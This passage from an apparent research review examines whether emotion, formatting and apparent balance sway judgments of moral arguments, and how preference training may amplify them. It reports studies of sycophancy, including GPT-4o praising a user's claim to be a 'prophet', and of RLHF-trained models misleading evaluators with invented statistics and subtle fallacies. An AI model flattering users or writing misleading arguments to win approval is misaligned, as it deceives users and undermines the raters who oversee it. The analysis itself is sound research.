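People found a fallacy of some kind in about 91% of the original arguments and 86% of the emotional ones. They were also worse at identifying the type of fallacy in the emotional arguments. Their F1 score fell from 0.563 for the original arguments to an average of 0.482 for the emotional ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when people miss a type of fallacy or see it where it isn't. The score fell least when an image was added (0.505) and more with loaded words (0.473) or stories (0.468).

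Length doesn't seem to explain the drop. Using loaded language made an argument only about four or five words longer in the trial, and across the main experiment people did better on versions with more added text. Chen and colleagues suggest that an added story or image leaves the original fallacy intact and visible, whereas loaded words are mixed into it.

Every argument in the experiment was fallacious, so the results can't show whether emotion made people worse at telling fallacious arguments from sound ones or only more willing to answer "none".

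The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average, a much smaller difference than even the small effect of coloured type on judged truth. The participants were wary because they had taken a short quiz on fallacies and knew they were looking for mistakes. They rated 59% of the arguments "not convincing at all". Readers without such a warning might respond more strongly to emotional language, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

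The emotions people felt were more closely related to how they judged the arguments. Participants named the emotion they felt most strongly, and in about half the cases they reported none. They rated arguments that made them feel fear, sadness or enjoyment about 0.3 standard deviations more convincing than arguments that stirred no emotion, and they rated arguments that made them feel anger or disgust less convincing. People who felt fear or sadness were also worst at identifying the fallacy, and those who felt enjoyment were best. These findings are correlational. Fear may have impaired people's judgment, or they may have felt afraid because the argument had already convinced them.

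The paper's examples also show how hard it is to add emotion without changing the argument. In one example, the original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The emotional version added the joy of watching them "playfully dart around the room", which is a better reason to think ferrets are good company than their popularity. In another, the claim that people who don't like K-pop are racist became a claim about people who hate it. Both rewrites kept the original fallacy but changed the premises or the conclusion, so a change in ratings may not be a response to tone.

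Moral arguments make this separation even harder because they are often partly about emotions. Chen and colleagues reject the common practice of treating every emotional appeal as a fallacy, since fear is a reasonable response to a burning house. The sentence "Your sister will be heartbroken if she learns of the debt from a bailiff" is emotional, but it also describes a harm that is relevant to whether to tell her now. Calling her husband a monster adds emotion but no reason. An experimenter who removes both sentences to make the argument neutral also removes a relevant premise.

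## Do visible structure and apparent balance raise ratings?

A writer can make an argument look organised and fair without improving its reasons. Headings and words such as "therefore" suggest that someone has worked out the steps, and a sentence beginning "Some people will object" suggests that the writer has considered the other side. Chatbot users tend to vote for answers with more bold type and headings, though it is unclear whether the formatting itself causes this preference. In research on human persuasion, answering objections makes a message slightly more persuasive on average, while mentioning them without answering them makes it slightly less so. Hardly any of this evidence comes from ratings of moral arguments.

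### Layout, signposts and logic

Layout is how a text looks on the page, including its headings, lists and bold type. Signposting is the use of words such as "first", "additionally" and "therefore" to show how sentences relate. Logical structure is the support the premises give the conclusion.

The short version of the prisoner argument has no headings or lists, but the word "therefore" is an important signpost in "Society may therefore use convicted prisoners as subjects in drug trials". It presents the conclusion as following from the prisoners' debt and the creditor's right to collect, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Deleting "therefore", or putting the last sentence in bold under the heading "Conclusion", would leave the same gap in the reasoning. An argument can also have logical structure without any signposts. "Your sister would want to know. Tell her" gives a reason and a conclusion,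 and readers see the connection for themselves.

Some signposts, such as "because", add content. "He gambled and he lost his job" describes two events, while "He lost his job because he gambled" adds that the first caused the second. A signpost such as "therefore" can also help careful readers by marking a step they need to check, but less careful readers may take it as a sign that the step is sound.

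### Bold type wins votes, or goes with whatever does

Formatting can change a verdict, at least when the judge is a language model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers to a speculative question and preferred the one that drew on religious, literary and philosophical sources. When the other answer was presented with bold type and lists, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

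People may not respond as GPT-4 did. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared human votes on Chatbot Arena with the verdicts of seven model judges. It found reliable differences in the weight people and models gave to bold text and length, but not in the weight they gave to headings, lists or "causal markers", presumably words such as "because" and "therefore". People could still be rewarding such words as much as the models do.

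The best recent evidence on how people judge answers comes from the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed in September 2026. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the figures control for which model wrote each answer, and the last column uses slightly fewer votes.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
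|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not reliable) |

The association between lists and winning nearly disappears once the analysis includes the other variables, and the remaining associations are small. If two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win, 11% higher odds give the one with more bold type about a 53% chance.

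The French site has no category for moral questions, but a few of its categories are closely related. In an analysis that adjusted for formatting but not for length, bold type was associated with 22% higher odds across all topics. The increase was 64% for politics and government, 44% for law and justice, and 22% for society and social issues. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into this order because the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. When users asked for advice, bold type was associated with 39% higher odds, while headings and lists made no detectable difference. That estimate comes from only 2,618 votes, and the researchers identified these requests with keyword rules that had not been validated on these data.

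Bold type also mattered less in longer conversations. After controlling for length and language, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds when users voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% after two or more. The figure for variety of vocabulary, which a user can notice only by reading, fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits from the start, so these results don't establish that people look past formatting once they engage with the text.

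All of these figures are correlations. Bold type might win votes because it looks authoritative, or because it helps users find the answer to their question. Models that write better answers may also format them more, and the models that users preferred did use more formatting on average (a correlation of 0.60). If bold type wins votes by helping readers find the conclusion of a moral argument, the effect would be fairly harmless, because they would have more time to check whether anything supports that conclusion.

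### Does analytical wording persuade?

The experiments closest to testing signposting compare messages that spell out an argument with messages that leave part of it unstated. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Messages that stated their overall conclusion were more persuasive than those that didn't (average r = 0.10 across 17 studies), as were messages that laid out their supporting arguments more fully (r = 0.14 across 18 studies). A correlation of 0.10 is small. If persuasion follows a bell curve, a random reader of a message with a stated conclusion would be more persuaded than a random reader of one without it about 56% of the time.

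These experiments tested more than signposting, because spelling out an argument adds statements as well as connecting words. The added statements can give readers more to object to. Spelling out the prisoner argument in full, for example, would expose the missing premise that almost everyone rejects. The paper mentions this general risk, but the explicit versions were still more persuasive on average.

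Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, examined analytical writing in debates and recorded who won. They recruited 900 people in the United States for short written debates on social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In some debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

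When GPT-4 had personal information, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 was more persuasive than people.

GPT-4's writing scored much higher than the human writing on a measure of analytical language. It was also harder to read, and it was shorter, partly because the researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A further analysis showed that GPT-4 relied heavily on logical reasoning and facts, while people told more stories and appealed more to trust and to what they had in common with their opponents.

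Salvi and colleagues described the differences in style but never varied them, so their study does not show that GPT-4 persuaded people by sounding logical. Their results also count against the idea that style explains why personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive, because GPT-4 wrote in much the same way with and without it. The researchers suspect that the information helped GPT-4 choose which issues to raise. An analytical style might still have contributed something in both conditions, and the experiment was too imprecise to rule that out.

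The program that measured analytical language sorts words into categories using a dictionary. It doesn't check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so the prisoner argument could score well and still skip its most important step.

In Salvi and colleagues' study, participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI in about three quarters of their debates with it. Those who believed their opponent was an AI, rightly or wrongly, moved further towards the opponent's view. But when Garcia and colleagues studied moral dilemmas, readers agreed less with answers they thought a machine had written. Both findings are correlations. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to a machine, or may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were well written.

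### Mentioning objections and answering them

A text can also seem good because it looks fair. Persuasion researchers have studied this for decades by comparing one-sided messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with two-sided messages, which mention them. A two-sided message that also tries to answer them is called refutational.

O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis separated the two kinds of two-sided message. Refutational messages, which answer the objections they mention, were more persuasive than one-sided messages (average r = 0.08 across 42 studies), while messages that left objections unanswered were less persuasive (average r = −0.05 across 65 studies). By the same calculation as before, a reader of a refutational message would be more persuaded than a reader of a one-sided message about 55% of the time. For a reader of a message with unanswered objections, the figure is about 47%.

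O'Keefe also examined credibility, which is closer to the impression of fairness. Outside advertising, messages that answered objections were more credible than one-sided messages, but messages that only mentioned objections were not. In advertising, mentioning a drawback without answering it increased credibility, though not persuasion. Perhaps people expect advertisers to hide a product's faults and are pleasantly surprised when they don't. People who expect a chatbot to argue for one side might react the same way, but we can't tell from these studies.

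Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) found the same order in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, which tested 17 messages. Refutational messages persuaded most, followed by one-sided messages and then messages that raised objections without answering them. *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* also reports this order and interprets the results as support for the discounting hypothesis, the idea that people trust a message less when they suspect that it leaves out the other side.

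A later analysis makes these averages look much less useful for predicting how a particular text will do. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalyzed the 1999 data and found an overall difference between one-sided and two-sided messages of r = −0.002, which is practically zero. This is consistent with the earlier result because the small gain from answering objections and the small loss from leaving them unanswered nearly cancel out when combined.

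More importantly, the results varied widely. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar new study would probably fall. For two-sided versus one-sided messages, the interval was −0.28 to 0.27, so a new study could plausibly find a moderate advantage for either. Part of that spread comes from mixing the two kinds of two-sided message, but separating cases by a single condition seldom made the direction of the effect predictable. Across all the message choices they reviewed, 90 of the 93 intervals they calculated for particular kinds of message or audience still included effects in both directions. Answering objections is therefore slightly more likely to persuade than ignoring them, but it could easily make a given text less persuasive.

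### Balanced answers from a machine

An experiment on political questions, several of them plainly moral, provides stronger evidence about machine-written text. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then showed each person one randomly chosen AI answer per issue. GPT-5.4 wrote some answers for one side only. Others were "balanced", with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Participants rated how much they approved of each answer, and the table shows their approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

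| Answer | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Balance raised approval by about 0.21 among readers who would otherwise have seen an answer that disagreed with them, and lowered it by about 0.06 among those who would have seen one that agreed with them. With equal numbers of readers in each group, average approval rises from 0.61 to about 0.69. Only half of the readers preferred balance to the alternative, so a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that people in general like it.

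Stray and colleagues also asked people whether each answer was fair. On average, fairness ratings for a balanced answer and for a one-sided answer that agreed with the reader differed by no more than 2%. So readers who like a text's conclusion don't seem to need any sign of balance to call the text fair. Their ratings of approval, fairness and bias also rose and fell together, which suggests that people were mostly reporting one overall impression.

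On some issues, readers disliked answers that included the other side. Conservative readers' approval of answers on abortion dropped by 26% when the answers were balanced instead of supportive of their view. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." People with firm moral convictions may see balance as a fault, which is not necessarily unreasonable, since few people would want a balanced answer about slavery.

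The balanced answers were not moral arguments in the sense used here, because they didn't defend a conclusion. They also presented the case for each side without responding to either. The experiment therefore shows how people react when a machine presents both sides, but not whether they rate the quality of a one-sided case higher when it mentions an objection. No published experiment seems to have tested that with machine-written moral arguments. That apparent balance raises ratings of such arguments is an inference from this study and from older research on persuasion. One earlier result counts against it, since readers in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment did not reliably judge GPT-4 less biased than the students.

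### Three ways to treat an objection

The prisoner argument could deal with opposition in several ways. The simplest is to name an objection and move on:

> Some people will object that prisoners keep a right over their own bodies. Even so, the debt remains.

A writer could also answer a weak version of the objection:

> Some people will object that nobody should ever be held to anything against their will. But prison holds people against their will, and few of us would abolish it.

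Or the writer could take on the strongest version:

> The strongest objection is that a debt does not permit every way of collecting it. For example, a bank may not take a borrower's kidney. But a borrower has only failed to pay, while a violent criminal has injured another person's body, and anyone who does that loses the same protection for their own body.

Naming the objection gives readers no new reason to accept the conclusion. The reply to the weak version gives a correct reason, since most people accept that the state may sometimes use force, but it doesn't help because the question was whether the state may force someone to undergo medical experiments.

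The reply to the strongest version addresses the gap by adding the premise that people who injure others lose the right not to be injured. That would explain why this debt differs from a bank loan. Many readers will reject the premise, which also seems to permit the state to beat people convicted of assault. And because it covers only violent criminals, the writer would have to narrow a conclusion about all convicted prisoners. The argument is still better than before, because readers who disagree now know which claim to dispute.

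A reader in a hurry may think all three passages are fair, because each one mentions an opposing view and responds to it. The reader has to think of a better objection than the one on the page to see that the second reply misses the point. People who already accept the conclusion have little reason to try. Even attentive readers may not think of one, because the students in the Nijmegen experiment rarely wrote down anything about the planted flaws.

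O'Keefe's results suggest that readers outside advertising are not so easily impressed by the first passage, since mentioning an objection without answering it did not increase credibility. The results are less informative about the difference between the other two passages, because O'Keefe sorted messages by whether they tried to refute opposing arguments, which would count both replies as refutational. If readers can't tell the two replies apart, a writer gains as much from defeating a weak objection as from answering a strong one, with much less effort.

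A writer who has no good answer to the strongest objection can admit this, leave the objection out, or answer a weaker one instead. Admitting it is the honest choice, but judging by O'Keefe's averages, it would persuade slightly fewer readers than leaving the objection out, while answering a weaker one might persuade slightly more. These differences may not hold for moral arguments.

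## Does training on ratings teach models to write this way?

Bold type, a firm tone or an extra paragraph usually shifts a reader's judgment only a little. But developers use ratings to train models, and training can turn raters' slight preference into a habit that appears in almost every answer. Experiments have demonstrated parts of this process, mostly with factual questions and small models. One study traced the process with moral arguments, but a machine rated them.

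### From votes to habits

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. First, people choose the better of two answers to the same question, for many pairs of answers. Second, developers train another program, the reward model, to predict these choices, because asking people to rate every answer written during training would cost too much. The reward model takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, called its reward. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry formula from the chatbot rankings, applied to single answers instead of whole models. Third, they adjust the language model to write answers that earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

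Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the last step does to a model's answers. If it works perfectly, then for every possible answer:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly training favours higher reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write the same argument in a plain or a polished style, and raters choose the polished version 55% of the time (an invented figure). The odds that raters choose the polished version are then 55 to 45, or about 1.22. If these are the only two versions, training multiplies the model's odds of writing the polished one by 1.22 to the power β.

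| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share of polished answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model writes polished prose as often as raters choose it. Beyond that point, it writes polished prose more often than raters choose it, because training rewards the higher-scoring style every time rather than 55% of the time.

Good reasoning can spread in the same way if raters notice it. If they chose an argument without a gap over one with a gap 70% of the time, sound reasoning would spread much faster than polish. But if they barely noticed the gap and chose the better argument only 52% of the time, the share of arguments without the gap would rise from 50% to just 69% at β = 10, while the share of polished ones would reach 88%. The second case seems realistic, because the Nijmegen students hardly ever mentioned the planted flaws.

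Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the answers the model already writes, those with the trait have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than those without it. If the model never uses headings, or always does, training can't make them more common. As β grows, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards have more influence on these averages, so a trait can spread even if it lowers the reward on average. Real training only approximates the formula, so the percentages in my example are illustrations, not forecasts.

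Their main subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. This matters for moral arguments because raters with belief bias reward the model for telling them what they already think. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an extreme case from April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o. A user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

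### What reward models learn to like

A reward model can distort raters' preferences as well as reproduce them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four open reward models and three commercial language models judged the same pairs.

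For jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs, usually because the models rated jargon higher than people did. In the researchers' example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Results for vagueness were similar. The models' choices also differed substantially from people's on length, and the models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

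The reward models had a much stronger preference for lists, choosing them 89.5% of the time, but here they largely agreed with people, differing on only about 13% of pairs. This suggests that the reward models reflect human judgments accurately, but if people overrate lists, an accurate reward model will pass that error on.

The preferences probably come partly from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices on which the four reward models had trained. When only one of two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, close to the invented 55% above. Raters may well have chosen the answers with jargon because the writer knew the subject and used its vocabulary. A reward model that learns the association will also reward jargon added to an ordinary answer.

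The experiment doesn't completely isolate style. In another of the paper's examples, the specific answer explains that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing a kind of fat, while the vague one says that exercise "supports health". The vague rewrite removed a reason, so the reward models' preference for it is more worrying, but it isn't only a preference about wording. The questions were also general or scientific, or expressed an opinion on something like modern art, so none of the results concern moral arguments specifically.

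Developers can correct some of this. The researchers retrained the reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the worse one had more of the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the retrained models favored lists less than people do.

### Wrong answers that convince people

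If raters reward whatever looks correct, training might teach a model to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in models that were small even at the time. The models answered questions about long texts or wrote computer programs. For the text questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to check it against the text. For the programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

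| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people's overall approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the untrained models', so they had not become lazier. The trained models defended wrong choices with more consistent arguments, subtler causal fallacies and better-invented evidence. After reading a passage of made-up statistics, one evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Invented statistics are false premises, not surface features, so these results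 are evidence about persuasive content at least as much as about style.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the result for text questions. They examined the original code and found that training cut the texts off so early that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the texts at all. Neither model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

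Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full texts, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would give, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but took most of the text away again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the text therefore seems to explain most of the improvement. However, they repeated only one of the three setups and did not ask people to judge the new answers, so we don't know whether the retrained model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. They also accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback.

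A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because real raters seldom have time to check a long source, and that cutting texts short is common in practice. I don't find this a convincing defence of the original paper, which presented its setup as ordinary training and mentioned neither restriction.

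But the restricted setup may be a better guide to moral arguments than the repaired one. A rater can look for gaps in the reasoning but can't consult a text to find out whether a promise outweighs a friend's safety. When raters can't check a premise, a merely plausible one gets the same reward as a true one. This is my inference, and neither group tested it.

### A model that graded its own moral arguments

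De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues hoped that rewarding a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas would also make it better at judging them. Their solver had confirmed 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. They paired each dilemma with each of the five ethical frameworks, which gave 780 tasks.

For each task, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The model considered the fifteen qualities in Wachsmuth's scheme before each judgment, but only its overall choice affected the reward.

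To test whether the model judged arguments as people do, the researchers gave it 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments from IBM-ArgQ-30k, which crowd workers had already rated. Each pair was shown in both orders. When the model chose the same argument both times, it agreed with the crowd 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 93.3% where the crowd had a strong preference and 55.0% where it had almost none. The model's choice was inconsistent on a third of the pairs, and counting half of those as agreements would lower overall agreement to about 69%.

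Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge rates arguments the way crowd workers do. If crowd workers give higher ratings to arguments with a firm tone, a judge that matches their ratings will too. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether the judge was rewarding soundness.

The judge did favour longer arguments, and the researchers tried to cancel this with a penalty:

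reward = strength − 0.3 × (length − average length) ÷ standard deviation of length

"Strength" comes from the pairwise judgments, and the average and standard deviation come from the eight arguments on the same task. The penalty worked within each group, where longer arguments stopped getting higher rewards. But answers still grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average, because if all eight arguments become 300 words longer, the average rises by the same amount and none of them is penalized for the increase.

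Each task appeared twice during training. From the first appearance to the second, the model's use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations. Its answers also got longer, and the rise was only 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for length. The model also used "because" and "though" less often and "thus" more often. One late answer opens with the claim that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". But "can", "may" and "might" also became more common, so calling the new style dogmatic would be too simple.

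The reward seems to have encouraged much of this. Among the features that changed consistently, "must" and similar words had the strongest link with reward, and most features with a reliable link changed in the rewarded direction. Still, arguments with more of these words may have won for another reason, such as reaching a clearer conclusion. Bullet points also became more common, although arguments with them received slightly less reward, so the judge's preferences don't explain every change.

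The researchers then tested the model on three existing sets of moral problems.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

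The model's verdicts became much steadier, but its judgment didn't improve. The drop on fables is small but larger than chance differences between fables would easily explain. Choosing a fable's moral also partly tests reading, so the drop doesn't prove that the model's ethics got worse. The framing result depends heavily on which model does the counting. When a larger model counted, the rate was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, which supports the direction of the change but not its level.

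Showing the untrained model just four well-chosen examples also reduced changed verdicts to 2.1%. If a user asks the same moral question twice and gets the same firm answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is good.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding moral arguments for quality changes how a model writes them, but it is narrow. The model was very small by current standards, with about 4 billion effective parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. They never used an independent judge in training, so the style may reflect the model's bias toward its own prose, and human raters might have rewarded something else.

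### Do commercial models only sound mature?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six familiar dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a broken promise, to 13 models already in use. They sorted the more than 600 responses by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles such as human rights.

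The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% for people. Only 10% were at stage 4, the most common stage among adults. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no reliable difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that preference training taught the models to talk like mature moral thinkers without reasoning like them.

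The study doesn't establish that training on ratings teaches models to write this way, though the idea is plausible, since raters presumably like appeals to dignity and rights. The kind of training a model had received made no statistically significant difference to its stage (p = 0.065). The researchers compared general preference training with training for coding and for reasoning, but had no group of models from before preference training. A model could also have picked up this vocabulary from the philosophy and journalism in its original training text.

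The paper also reports that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage, which would suggest that the reasons did not drive the choices. In Kohlberg's theory, though, the stage depends on the reason, not the choice. A person can refuse to steal a medicine out of fear of prison or out of respect for property as a universal right. The mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of incoherence than the paper claims.

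The larger problem is that language models did the scoring. The researchers compared three of them as judges, but models with similar training may all score principled vocabulary too highly. Even an accurate stage score doesn't measure soundness. The prisoner argument appeals to a debt owed to society and to the general rights of creditors, so a scorer might well place it at stage 5 despite the missing step in its reasoning.

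## Do trained and expert judges resist these cues?

The small model in the DeepMind project graded its own moral arguments, and the researchers checked its choices against those of crowd workers. A developer who trusts neither the model nor crowd workers could pay experts to rate the arguments instead.

Several kinds of expert might help with the prisoner argument, which claims that prisoners' debt to society justifies forcing them into drug trials. A criminologist knows the subject and could check a claim about reoffending. A logician knows how to analyse arguments and would look for the missing premise about how a creditor may collect a debt. Someone who has marked essays for twenty years can compare this argument with thousands of other texts. One person may have only one of these skills, so the criminologist might overlook the missing premise and the logician might believe a false statistic.

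An expert can also reject more bad arguments without being better at recognising them. In the invented example used earlier to explain sensitivity, readers accepted 84% of good polished arguments and 50% of flawed ones. Suppose an expert accepts 60% and 22%. The expert's sensitivity is barely higher, at 1.03 compared with 0.99, because the expert is stricter with all the arguments and rejects many more good ones too. The expert would seem to resist polish only if we looked at the flawed arguments alone, where acceptance fell by more than half. An expert who accepted 84% of the good arguments and 16% of the flawed ones would be much better at telling them apart, with a sensitivity of 1.99.

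### Subject knowledge and irrelevant brain scans

The best-known experiment on whether subject knowledge helps readers resist these cues used explanations from psychology, not moral arguments. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings and asked them to judge an explanation of each. The explanations were either good or bad, with or without irrelevant neuroscience.

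One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than what they know themselves. The neuroscience versions added a sentence saying that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

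That sentence adds a factual claim, so it isn't purely a surface feature. But because the claim explains nothing, it shouldn't make a bad explanation more satisfying. An unnecessary reference to Kant might have a similar effect in a moral argument.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the original study. In that study, 81 novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 neuroscience experts rated explanations, some of which included neuroscience. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Including neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when they included neuroscience.

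The experts therefore counted the neuroscience against good explanations rather than ignoring it. This is reasonable if they were judging the whole text, since an irrelevant claim makes a text worse. But the extra sentence should have made no difference if they were judging only whether the explanation gave a real reason.

For their own study, Väth and colleagues recruited 430 people online and recorded their level of education or expertise. Most participants rated four explanations, one of each kind, from −3 to 3. I calculated the rough estimates in the table from the researchers' statistical model. A value of 2 means adding irrelevant neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating, and a value below 1 means it lowered them.

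| Rater's level | Number of people | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High-school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in those fields | 51 | 0.6 |

In the same model, the odds of a higher rating were about twice as high for a good explanation as for a bad one. So for people whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised ratings about as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. The model assumes that the effect changes steadily from one level to the next, so the six rows are not separate measurements. The lower levels also measure general education more than knowledge of neuroscience.

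Expertise clearly changed how people reacted to the neuroscience, but it did not reliably widen the gap between their ratings of good and bad explanations. Some raters with years in academia gave mere restatements 2 or 3 points. More expert raters also tended to give lower ratings even when there was no neuroscience, so they seem to have been stricter in general and especially strict about irrelevant neuroscience. With only 84 people in the top two levels of expertise, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in telling good explanations from bad.

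Other results are more favourable to experts. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. In Väth and colleagues' own sample, which included people at every level, the averages were 0.89 and 0.20. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a good explanation would be higher than one of a bad explanation about 81% of the time among the experts in the 2019 study. The two studies used different samples and materials, so expertise may explain only part of the larger gap in the 2019 study.

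The effect on lay readers is small but fairly well supported. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience mildly influenced laypeople's ratings. But in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tested a broader version of the effect, in which irrelevant jargon from a more basic science makes an explanation more satisfying. They did not find it in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time.

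The neuroscience did not impress the Göttingen students in another of Väth and colleagues' experiments either. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 students rated an explanation of the finding about knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. These were biology and biochemistry students in a lecture on good scientific practice, so they may have been more critical than usual. They also judged only one finding, and results varied so much from year to year that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings.

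If these results carry over to moral arguments, a criminologist should be less impressed by irrelevant criminology than other readers are. That would help the criminologist judge claims about reoffending, but it wouldn't settle whether a debt to society permits forced drug trials.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers are the obvious experts on moral premises. They spend years comparing cases and looking for principles that fit them, so one might expect them to be less influenced by how a case is presented.

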